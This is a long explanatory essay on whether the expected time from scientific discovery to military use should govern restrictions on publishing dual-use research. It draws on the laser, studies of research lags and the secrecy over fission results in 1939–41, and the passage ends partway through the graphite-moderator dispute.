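# Should the time lag from scientific discovery to military use determine publication restrictions?

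## What is the lag, and what can be restricted?

The lag from scientific discovery to military use is the time between the first publication or demonstration of a result and a stated use of it by armed forces. It has been a few years for some discoveries and many decades for others. Governments, journals and scientists sometimes delay or withhold results that could help someone build a weapon. One simple rule would base that decision on the expected lag, holding back results that could soon become weapons and publishing those that could become weapons only in the distant future. Judging this rule requires distinguishing between the several lags of a single discovery, and between kinds of restriction, which range from a government secrecy order to an editor's request to cut a paragraph.

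Publication here means any release of a result to the public, whether as a journal paper, a conference talk, a genome sequence in a database, or an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Restriction has to come before release because nobody can recall a paper that thousands of people have read.

The problem arises because much research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both civilian and military or harmful purposes. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces the American debate from nuclear physics, its classic case, to biology, where worry grew sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001. Because almost any work in the life sciences could count as dual-use, a US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, defined a narrower class called "dual use research of concern". This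 is research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel.

### From result to weapon

A discovery usually goes through six stages as it is adopted for military use. Someone publishes a result, often a theory or a design. Someone shows in a laboratory that it works (proof of principle). Engineers build a prototype of a weapon or a military device. Armed forces use it for the first time outside tests (first operational use), then use it as a matter of course (routine use), and at some point a rival's forces use it too. The lag can be measured between any two of these stages, which gives fifteen possible lags.

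The US Department of Defense grades technologies on a similar scale of nine readiness levels. Level 1 is the observation of basic principles, level 7 is a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and level 9 is a system proven in successful missions. The scale ends there because its purpose is to manage a country's own purchases. For decisions about publication, the date when a rival could use the technology often matters more, because governments usually withhold papers to slow a rival's military.

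The laser, a device that emits a narrow, intense beam of light, has unusually well-documented dates for all six stages. Einstein described the underlying effect, stimulated emission, in 1916. According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, the physicists Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow published the theory of an "optical maser" on 15 December 1958, and Theodore Maiman fired the first working laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in California on 16 May 1960.

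The weapon that followed used the laser to mark the target. According to *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Correll, 2010), one aircraft held the beam on the target, and the reflected light spread upward in a cone. A second aircraft dropped a bomb into the cone, and a seeker in the bomb's nose moved the fins to keep the reflection in the centre of its view. Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments, designed the system as a kit to bolt onto ordinary bombs, and every part except the seeker was already available.

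| Stage | Event | Date | After the 1958 paper | After the 1960 device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Schawlow and Townes publish the theory | 15 December 1958 | – | – |
| Proof of principle | Maiman's ruby laser works | 16 May 1960 | 1 year 5 months | – |
| Prototype | Texas Instruments wins the contract for its bomb kit | 1967 | 8–9 years | about 7 years |
| First operational use | US aircraft drop laser-guided bombs in Vietnam | 23 May 1968 | 9 years 5 months | 8 years |
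| Routine use | The US Air Force drops more than 10,500 in a year | from February 1972 | about 13 years | just under 12 years |
| Use by a rival | Soviet troops fire a laser-guided mortar round in Afghanistan | June 1985 | 26½ years | 25 years |

The lag from the first working device is eight years to first operational use, almost twelve to routine use and twenty-five to use by a rival. If the count starts from Einstein's work instead, the lag to first operational use is fifty-two years.

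The Air Force Historical Foundation gives 23 May 1968 for the first combat use, but Correll calls the flights of May to August 1968 a combat test, so a strict reader could date the first operational use a few months later. The eight-year lag also doesn't measure how hard the engineering was. The first five years passed before Colonel Joseph Davis, at an Air Force proving ground in Florida, began looking for a bomb that would land within 30 feet of its target, and combat use followed about three years later. Politics then delayed routine use. The White House had halted the bombing of North Vietnam before the new bombs could be used there, and for almost four years crews used them only in South Vietnam and Laos, where good targets were few. On 13 May 1972, after the campaign resumed, 26 laser-guided bombs wrecked the Thanh Hoa bridge, which 871 earlier sorties had failed to knock out.

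The rival's date is the least certain. According to Grau's *The High-Precision Tulip*, Soviet gunners received the mortar round for testing in April 1985 and used it that June against a guerrilla stronghold near the Panjshir valley. Another Soviet laser-guided weapon may have been used in combat earlier, so twenty-five years is an upper limit. Such dates are hard for outsiders to establish even at the time. The CIA's *Afghanistan Situation Report* (1986) said only that the Soviet air force "may be" using precision-guided munitions.

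The laser took far longer to become a weapon in its own right than to become a pointer, although the idea of a laser weapon excited people first. Reporters asked Maiman in 1960 whether the laser was a death ray. Hecht's *Half a Century of Laser Weapons* follows the American attempts to build one, which shot down a weakened drone in 1973 and a missile in 1978. An American airborne system destroyed two test missiles in 2010 and then lost its funding. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) was the first announcement by a government that its soldiers had shot down enemy threats with high-power lasers in a war, 65 years after Maiman's device. Those lasers were prototypes for a more powerful system, Iron Beam, which reached the Israeli military in December 2025 but was still not operational the next August, as Zomer reported in *Iron Beam delivered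 to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (2026). The date a weapon is delivered is therefore a poor substitute for the date it is first used. A lag also means very little unless the use is named, because the laser's lag was eight years as a pointer and 65 as a weapon.

### Who else can find it, and who can copy it

Withholding a result delays a rival only if the rival does not find it independently. Independent rediscovery was common in the race for the laser. Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia who had talked with Townes about a related technique, worked out a laser resonator by himself and had his notebook notarized on 13 November 1957, more than a year before the Schawlow–Townes paper. In the Soviet Union, according to Invention & Technology, Alexander Prokhorov independently proposed an open resonator, a central part of the design, and published it in 1958.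 An American ban on the Schawlow–Townes paper would therefore have kept little about the resonator from Soviet physicists.

How quickly others can copy a discovery depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. TRG, the defence contractor that had hired Gould, built its own ruby laser within three weeks of the news, working from press reports, even though the published photographs showed a different design from the one that had worked. But TRG also had a contract of nearly a million dollars to build a laser and people who already knew the problem well. A laboratory without that money and experience would have learned much less from the same reports. A publication can therefore shorten the lag by years for an experienced group but barely change it for a novice.

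### Ways of restricting publication

American rules include the widest range of restrictions. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006), a Congressional Research Service overview written for Congress, describes most of them. Much depends on whether work counts as fundamental research, which means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. The restrictions follow, roughly from strictest to mildest.

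Classification is a government order that limits information to people with security clearance. A directive that President Reagan issued in 1985 made it the proper tool for controlling federally funded fundamental research. Agencies are to decide whether to classify the research before they award the grant. The directive still defined federal policy in 2006. Information on atomic weapons is "born classified", even when private researchers produce it without government money.

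The laser shows how badly timed a restriction can be. In 1959 the Pentagon classified the TRG project, which was funded by its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and refused Gould a clearance because of his past involvement with communists, so he could not work on his own idea. Schawlow and Townes had already published theirs. Hecht's *The First Time the Laser Was Classified* describes the dispute behind the order as a cause of delay at both ARPA and Bell Labs. The dispute also hastened some disclosures, because managers at Bell Labs feared that the Pentagon would classify all laser research and urged one of their physicists, Ali Javan, to present and publish early work. From 1966 to 1970 the government kept secret the gasdynamic laser, a high-power type that draws its energy from hot expanding gas. It shot down test targets but never became a weapon.

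A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the invention described in a patent application. It can apply to people who have never taken government money.

Export controls are licensing rules for sending goods, software or technical information to foreigners. In the United States the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items and the State Department licenses arms. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone passes controlled information to a foreign national without transferring a physical object. In the 1980s the Defense Department pulled papers from a scientific convention because foreigners without licences would be in the audience. Fundamental research is exempt if the university has accepted no other limits on publishing it.

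Under that proviso, a university that accepts a contract clause letting the funding agency review manuscripts before publication may lose the exemption and fall under export control as well. Two university associations counted 103 such clauses offered to 20 universities over six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts that contained them.

In prepublication review, an authority reads a manuscript before it is published and may or may not have the power to change it. When review is voluntary, authors or editors ask for advice and may ignore it. The National Academies report that the biosecurity board reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. One described the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The board approved it with suggested changes, and the journal *Science* published it without those changes to the text. Scientists can also agree among themselves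 to keep silent, as physicists working on nuclear fission did before the United States entered the Second World War.

A paper can report a finding without the details needed to reproduce it. Authors asked the American Society for Microbiology for permission to omit such details in its journals, and the society refused. Its former president Ronald Atlas argued that scientists who cannot repeat an experiment cannot check it, so errors go undetected. The objection has force because the details a referee needs to reproduce a result are often the ones that would help an attacker.

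Temporary withholding delays the release of a result until a date or an event, such as the repair of a weakness. In 2005 a letter from a US health official delayed a paper that modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. After a meeting with government representatives, the National Academy of Sciences published the paper as originally accepted. In 2013 Californian researchers withheld genetic information about a new botulinum strain because no antidote was known. The relevant delay for temporary withholding is the time to defence, which is how long it takes to build and spread protection against a use of the result. Defenders can sometimes start before the threat exists. For example, people can install encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography) before anyone has a quantum computer able to break the older methods.

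### Four meanings of the question

Whether the lag should "determine" restrictions can mean four different things:

1. A short lag is necessary. Authorities may restrict a result only if military use is near.
2. A short lag is sufficient. If military use is near, that alone justifies restriction.
3. The lag is one factor among several, alongside the severity of the harm, the value of the research and the chance of rediscovery.
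4. The lag sets the duration. Other grounds decide whether to restrict a result, and the lag decides for how long.

A single discovery that was far from military use, but that scientists should still have kept quiet about, would refute the claim that a short lag is necessary to justify restriction. The claim that a short lag is sufficient would fail if a result close to military use did more good published than it would have done secret, perhaps because rivals already had it or defenders needed it. The claim that the lag is one factor is much harder to refute, but also harder to use, because two officials can both accept it and decide the same case in opposite ways.

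Any version with a threshold must also specify the stage at which the count ends. Suppose the limit is ten years from the first working device. The laser falls within that limit if the count ends at first operational use, which makes Maiman's paper a candidate for restriction, but well outside it if the count ends at the known Soviet use. Officials in 1960 knew neither date of use and would have had to rely on a forecast.

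How the lag should affect the length of a restriction depends on what is supposed to end it. If secrecy lasts until the weapon is in use, the most distant dangers get the longest secrecy. If it only has to last long enough for a defence to be ready in time, a longer lag means less secrecy. Suppose a weapon follows publication by *L* years, the defence takes *D* years, and trusted people can work on the defence while the result is secret. Withholding the result for *w* years moves the weapon to year *w* + *L*, so the defence arrives in time if *w* is at least *D* − *L*. With a lag of three years and a defence that takes five, two years of withholding are enough; with a lag of ten years, none is needed. But if another group finds and publishes the same result after one year, the weapon arrives in year four, a year before the defence, and withholding the result for a second year does not delay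 it.

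## How long are the lags when many cases are measured?

The formula for withholding depends on *L*, the number of years between a publication and the weapon that follows from it. Nobody knows *L* when a manuscript arrives, so an official would have to estimate it from the lags of earlier discoveries. Researchers have measured such lags since the 1960s, first by interviewing people who worked on weapon components and later by tracing citations through millions of patents. Typical values range from under seven years to more than twenty, largely because researchers chose different events as the start and end of the lag.

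### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its spending on research had bought better weapons. Its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969. Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two sea mines, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Where they could, they compared each system with the older one it replaced. For every improvement, they asked the designers where the idea had come from, then questioned the people the designers named, and continued until they reached the originator. The teams documented 710 "research or exploratory development events", each defined as someone having a new idea and doing the work to test it.

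The project's director distinguished directed basic research, which sets out to solve an assigned problem, from undirected basic research, which aims to extend knowledge. Results of directed research entered the development of a weapon system about nine years after the initial idea, while some undirected results took 20 years or more. The nine-year figure only approximates the lag as defined here, because it starts at the idea, before publication, and ends at system development, before use. The C-141A transport aircraft entered service three and a half years after its development contract.

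The teams classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Less than a third of 1%, or at most two events, came from undirected research, done mainly to extend knowledge. The figure of 20 years or more therefore seems to be based on very few cases.

The time window also limited the lags the teams could find. They generally traced technology back only to about 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so a technology event from 1945 could be at most nine years old by then. For the C-141A, whose contract dates from 1961, the limit was sixteen years. The average lag of about nine years is therefore partly a result of the cutoff.

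Project Hindsight's teams did not count the older science used in the weapons. They traced fewer than 16% of the technology events to science done after 1935. The other events applied nineteenth-century theory, came from empirical work or needed no scientific explanation. If an engineer in 1958 used Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism from the 1860s, to design a radar antenna, the teams would have counted the design but not the equations. The lag to military use would be a few years if measured from the design and nearly a century if measured from the equations.

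The teams also seldom found a single event that explained much of a weapon's improvement. Moving from the Minuteman I missile to Minuteman II took some 50 advances, and one of the new sea mines took more than 100, though a better howitzer needed only five to seven. The director pointed out that the transistor would have been of little value in a missile's guidance computer if capacitors had still been large and leaky and transformers had still used huge iron cores. How long one result takes to reach military use thus depends on when the other parts become available. Withholding one advance out of a hundred delays a weapon only if engineers cannot find a substitute. The director expected the first atomic bomb to be an exception, because a small number of discoveries in physics accounted for most of it.

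### The quarrel over how far back to look

Early results from Hindsight were awkward for the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funded a great deal of undirected science. The Foundation commissioned researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago to study the question again. They published *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) a year before the Defense Department issued its final report on Hindsight.

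The Chicago researchers chose five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a chemist's technique for trapping reactive molecules in a solid). They traced the events behind each innovation, going back as far as the 1850s, and classified each event as non-mission research (done for knowledge without special regard to its use), mission-oriented research, or development. All five innovations originated in non-mission research, which made up about 70% of the events and peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The ferrite history, for example, spans more than half a century, from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s, with the most activity in the 1930s.

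TRACES reports that, 20 years before the innovation, researchers had completed 70% of the non-mission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A study that looked back only 20 years would therefore have missed most of the undirected science and kept most of the directed work, which is roughly what Hindsight's teams did. The two sides could both be right about the events they had counted and still disagree about the importance of basic science.

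The window explains only part of the gap. Cutting TRACES off at 20 years would have lowered the share of non-mission research from about 70% to between 41% and 53%, still far above Hindsight's third of 1%. Classification probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight counted an idea only if someone had tested it in work that led to a weapon, a rule that tends to leave out general science. For TRACES, a separate group classified the events for each innovation. The definition of mission-oriented research required a specific application, so a group that read it strictly would have classified a lot of loosely practical work as non-mission. TRACES also stopped at the innovation, whereas Hindsight included later engineering. For Minuteman II, 60% of the events came after development had started. Each agency ended up with evidence for the kind of research it funded, which is a reason to treat both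 sets of percentages with some suspicion.

Decades later, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) of the US National Defense University repeated the exercise on a smaller scale. They had a year and a half for the work, whereas Hindsight had used more than 100 people over four years. Their report, *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, identified 134 events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They too counted only improvements over the previous system, and most of their events fell late in development. They acknowledged that this left out earlier science, and noted that a history of the tank's infrared sights could have started with quantum theory in the early twentieth century and continued through the solid-state physics of mid-century.

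Lyons and colleagues also disagreed with the 1969 report's conclusion that science mostly helps engineers understand the things they are already working with. In the four Army systems, basic research directly supplied the foundations, usually well before the weapons programme began.

For a rule on publication, TRACES's 20 to 30 years suits a paper that reports a new physical effect, and Hindsight's nine years suits one that reports a better gyroscope bearing. Someone who swapped the two figures would expect a weapon from the physical effect much too early and military use of the bearing much too late.

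### Counting citations

Tracing by interview is slow and depends on what people remember. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), instead used citations to link 4.8 million patents to 32 million scientific papers. They measured each paper's distance from the nearest patent. A paper that a patent cites has distance 1. A paper has distance 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on.

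Suppose a 2016 patent on a radar antenna cites a 2010 paper on antenna design. The design paper cites a 2003 paper on an algorithm, which cites a theorem from 1991. The design paper is at distance 1 with a delay of 6 years, the algorithm at distance 2 with a delay of 13 years, and the theorem at distance 3 with a delay of 25 years. If another patent cites the theorem directly, the theorem moves to distance 1, because distance is the length of the shortest citation path to any patent.

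Ahmadpoor and Jones found a mean delay of 6.66 years for papers at distance 1 and 19.62 years for papers at distance 6. The delay rises by about 2.6 years per step on average. Mathematics was the most distant field, and computer science was among the nearest. This pattern fits the older studies fairly well. Work close to an application reaches it in less than a decade, while work far from one takes about two decades or longer.

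These delays end at a patent, though, and most patents have nothing to do with weapons. Even a patented military design may still be years from a prototype and further still from first operational use. A regulator who read 6.66 years as the time to a weapon would usually expect the weapon too early, and it might never arrive.

### Which papers lead to sensitive patents?

To measure lags closer to military use, researchers need to identify the patents that matter to defence. Seokbeom Kwon, who studies science policy at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, did this using US patent office records. The office flags some applications for a security review by federal authorities, which can lead to a secrecy order. Kwon published the analysis in *Science* on 4 June 2026, and Nature's *Science with military applications is cited more than civilian-only research* describes the method.

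Kwon studied about 600,000 papers from 1981 to 2005 that at least two US patents had cited by 2020. A paper counted as dual-use if the patent office had flagged one of the two patents for review. In effect, the flagged patent represents a security application and the other a civilian one. By this test, roughly 84,000 papers (14%) were dual-use. For about 0.2% of the papers, both patents had been flagged for review.

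US federal agencies produced or supported 41% of the dual-use papers in the early 1980s, but only 22% by 2005. Over the same years, the share with authors at institutions outside the United States or with money from international organisations rose from 35% to 54%. An American restriction tied to federal grants would therefore have covered about half as large a share of these papers in 2005 as in the early 1980s. Kwon also found that dual-use papers are cited more than the others, so broad restrictions on them would affect unusually influential work.

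Critics doubt that the 14% figure is so alarming. Michael Imperiale, a biosecurity policy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Nature that Kwon might be "vastly overestimating the amount of dual-use research", because outsiders don't know why the office flagged an application. David Gillum of Arizona State University objected that the definition is much wider than that of "dual use research of concern", the category that American oversight policy covers.

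A count from biology suggests how much the definition matters. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism or a gene a new or stronger ability, but people often use the term to mean dangerous virus research. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (Gene Godbold and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 of roughly 20,000 papers using the phrase in their title or abstract, fewer than one in a thousand, describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. The two percentages come from different collections of papers and do not contradict each other, but a rule built on Kwon's definition would cover a vast amount of work that biosecurity officials do not want to control.

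The method also errs in the other direction, by missing sensitive research. Kwon accepts that the most sensitive discoveries may never be published, and that the papers in the analysis are a small subset of all dual-use research. Patents under secrecy orders are also absent from public records, so the flagged patents in the data are ones that reviewers let through or later released. The method therefore finds research of marginal military interest more easily than research of central military interest.

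Kwon's test also works only in retrospect. The label on a 1985 paper may depend on a patent application from 2010, so no editor could have applied the test in 1985.

### Why measured lags mislead

All these methods start from results that found a use. Hindsight's director acknowledged this and restricted the study to research that had certainly gone into a weapon. Suppose that ten laboratories each publish a result in the same year. Armed forces use one result after five years, one after ten and one after fifteen, and they never use the other seven. Someone who traces the three weapons back will report a mean lag of ten years. But at publication, any given result had only a two in ten chance of being used within ten years.

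The date of a study also distorts the average. If the same study had been done twelve years after publication, it would have missed the fifteen-year case and found a mean lag of seven and a half years. Recent discoveries always look fast because those with longer lags have not yet been put to military use. Fields that have grown quickly, such as computer science, have a larger share of recent papers, which may explain part of their apparent speed. Kwon reduced the problem by leaving at least fifteen years between the last papers and the last patents, but a paper from 1981 still had 39 years to attract a flagged patent, while a paper from 2005 had only fifteen.

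Patent citations are an imperfect record of an invention's sources because they exist mainly to mark its legal limits. They can include papers the inventor never used and omit the paper or conversation that gave the inventor the idea. Secret military work may leave no public citations at all. Interviews avoid some of these problems, but Hindsight's teams had only about three months for each system and relied on old files and on memories going back as far as 25 years. The director estimated that they found between a third and a half of the events that a more exhaustive search might have identified.

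A better study would follow every paper published in a field in a given year and record how many had led to military use after five, ten and twenty years. Papers that never did would stay in the total. None of the studies described here did this, so none provides the figure an official needs, the probability that a new paper will lead to a weapon within a given time.

### Judging a single new paper

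Officials can still use the measured lags to sort papers roughly. A paper that solves a problem weapon engineers are already working on could plausibly enter a weapon system in under ten years. A theorem in pure mathematics will probably take decades, if it is ever used. Whether a weapons program already needs the result seems to be a better guide than the academic field, because 61% of Hindsight's events aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement from the start.

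An official could not use the published averages to predict when a particular result would reach military use. They are means, and a mean of nine years is compatible with many results that took three years and many that took fifteen. A rule that restricted everything with an expected lag below ten years would treat these results alike. A single paper can also have more than one lag, since more than 80% of Hindsight's events were used in more than one weapon system.

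Asking experts would be of limited help. The director of Hindsight noted that people who contribute knowledge, especially at the basic stages, seldom foresee many of its uses. Engineers close to the weapons also made mistakes. Development of the Bullpup missile, the C-141A aircraft and the Lance missile began after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The assurances were wrong in all three cases, and about 41% of the events behind Lance took place after its development had started. A journal editor would have little chance of predicting when a finding will be used in a weapon that nobody has yet proposed, since even engineers misjudged whether the science was ready for weapons they were about to build.

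The short lags also come mostly from research that a government already has power over. The Defense Department paid directly for 85% of Hindsight's events, and defence-oriented companies paid for another 9%. A department can classify such work when it awards the contract, without forecasting the lag. A time limit would matter most for papers by university and foreign scientists with no defence funding, and the nine-year average includes very few of those.

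## Did withholding papers on fission slow the atomic bomb?

Civilian scientists also discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, but armed forces took it up unusually fast. The discovery became public in January 1939. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August, so the lag to first operational use was about six and a half years. During those years physicists tried to keep some of their results from Germany, at first by private agreement and later through a committee that screened papers for the journals. Their attempt is the main historical evidence on whether scientists can lengthen a short lag by withholding results.

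In fission, a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, which splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. A country can obtain bomb material by separating out the uranium-235, which takes enormous factories, or by building a reactor that turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a country needed only one of these routes. Secrecy about reactors obstructed only the plutonium route.

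### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed large-scale atomic power as "moonshine" (*Nuclear Fission*, 1986). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, disagreed. That autumn he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. The patent office published it in September 1949, a month after the first Soviet atomic test.

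Szilard's patent contained little worth hiding. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who goes through it line by line on his blog, Restricted Data, concludes that it described "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass single neutrons and bound pairs of neutrons back and forth. This process could not grow, and it relied on a particle nobody had observed. Szilard did not know which element would work. A draft claim from March 1934 came closer by naming uranium and thorium, but he removed it from the final version.

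Historians also differ over what Szilard wanted from the patent. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which is based on the physicists' letters and on interviews, treats it as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard mainly hoped to make British officials notice the idea and pay for experiments. *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves the motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

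In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results among themselves without publishing them. He predicted that people would think this premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists found secrecy foreign to science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

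A rule based on the expected lag would have left the 1934 patent public, because the experts expected atomic energy to have no use. They were wrong, and the bomb came eleven years later. But publishing the patent would have done no harm, because the bomb depended on fission, which had not yet been discovered.

### Why the French group published

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Hahn published almost immediately. After that, the chain reaction was easy to think of. Only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years. Ord writes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer now each saw the possibility within about a week.

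An atomic bomb would work only if each fission released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi, at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he himself thought they should assume the worst would happen.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing. The letter did little to persuade Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission too, without mentioning secrecy. In mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature*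 that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. At the end of the month Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors submit papers as usual, to establish priority, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, went along with the plan although he doubted it would work. By Edward Teller's account, Bohr had insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* quotes that line in a call for secrecy at AI laboratories.

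Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now". His group believed in open science, and feared that rivals would publish first and the group would then lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and thought copies of private manuscripts would probably reach Germany anyway. Finally, they thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb that physicists then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium. But nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235.

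A misunderstanding contributed to the refusal. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Joliot-Curie's own cable, which Weart quotes, instead mentions a news release of 24 February about Richard Roberts's work in Washington. The cable is the better evidence. Roberts had seen only the few neutrons that fission fragments give off seconds later, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The French wrongly believed that the important news was already public in America.

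On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number makes a chain reaction plausible. In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and the War Office soon started a project.

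Weart and MIRI probably overstate what silence could have achieved. Weart calls the failure of the pact a disaster, and MIRI credits the French paper with setting off several national programmes. But *Nuclear Fission* describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939, and German physicists had everything Hahn had published. Still, only the Paris and Columbia groups were then making the difficult measurement reported in the French paper, so a successful pact might have delayed the German and British programmes by some months. A British delay would have mattered because British physicists later convinced the Americans that a bomb was practical.

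### The voluntary system of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein had led President Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, but the committee did nothing about secrecy. Szilard suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, whose careers could end if they withheld a paper. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of the committee's meetings told the scientists that they could censor themselves.

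Szilard had already begun to hold back work on fission. On 6 February he sent John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, a paper on reactors with a note that someone should make inquiries in Washington before it was published (Szilard 1940). He then asked Tate to delay printing it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Anderson and Fermi had measured how strongly carbon absorbs them, and Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, took Szilard's side and the number stayed secret.

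Two papers from that spring show how hard it was for authors to judge the military importance of their own work. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper, "Atomic Energy from U238". It predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest way to make a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

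The protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a more formal system. The Smyth Report dates his proposal for a censorship committee to an April meeting of the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. In an interview (Weart, 1975, *Gregory Breit*), Breit described a publications committee under Frank Jewett. Breit ran its uranium work and wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission. His committee passed these around by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the others only among a few researchers. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

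Nobody had to obey, but within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on fission. Several things had changed since the French refusal. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The invitation came from a member of the National Academy of Sciences rather than from refugees without posts. The promise about dates also reduced the fear of losing credit, and the journals kept that promise. APS News (2024) reproduces a letter of 5 March 1946 in which Tate forwarded the withheld papers for publication.

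### The graphite dispute

The carbon measurement is the strongest candidate for a secret that changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. The main choices were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was made at very few plants, and graphite, a form of carbon. Germany chose heavy water and never had enough.

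Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as a "cross section", an imaginary target area. Carbon's cross section is about 3 millibarns. Boron's is more than 200,000 times as large, so a few boron atoms per million can spoil graphite. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, the value that Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made their own measurement. They placed a neutron source in a sphere of Siemens graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length *L*, roughly how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. The absorption cross section follows from

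σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus. A diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns. Bothe burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself, with an uncertainty of 1. A colleague, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was useless as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched, meaning that it contained extra uranium-235.

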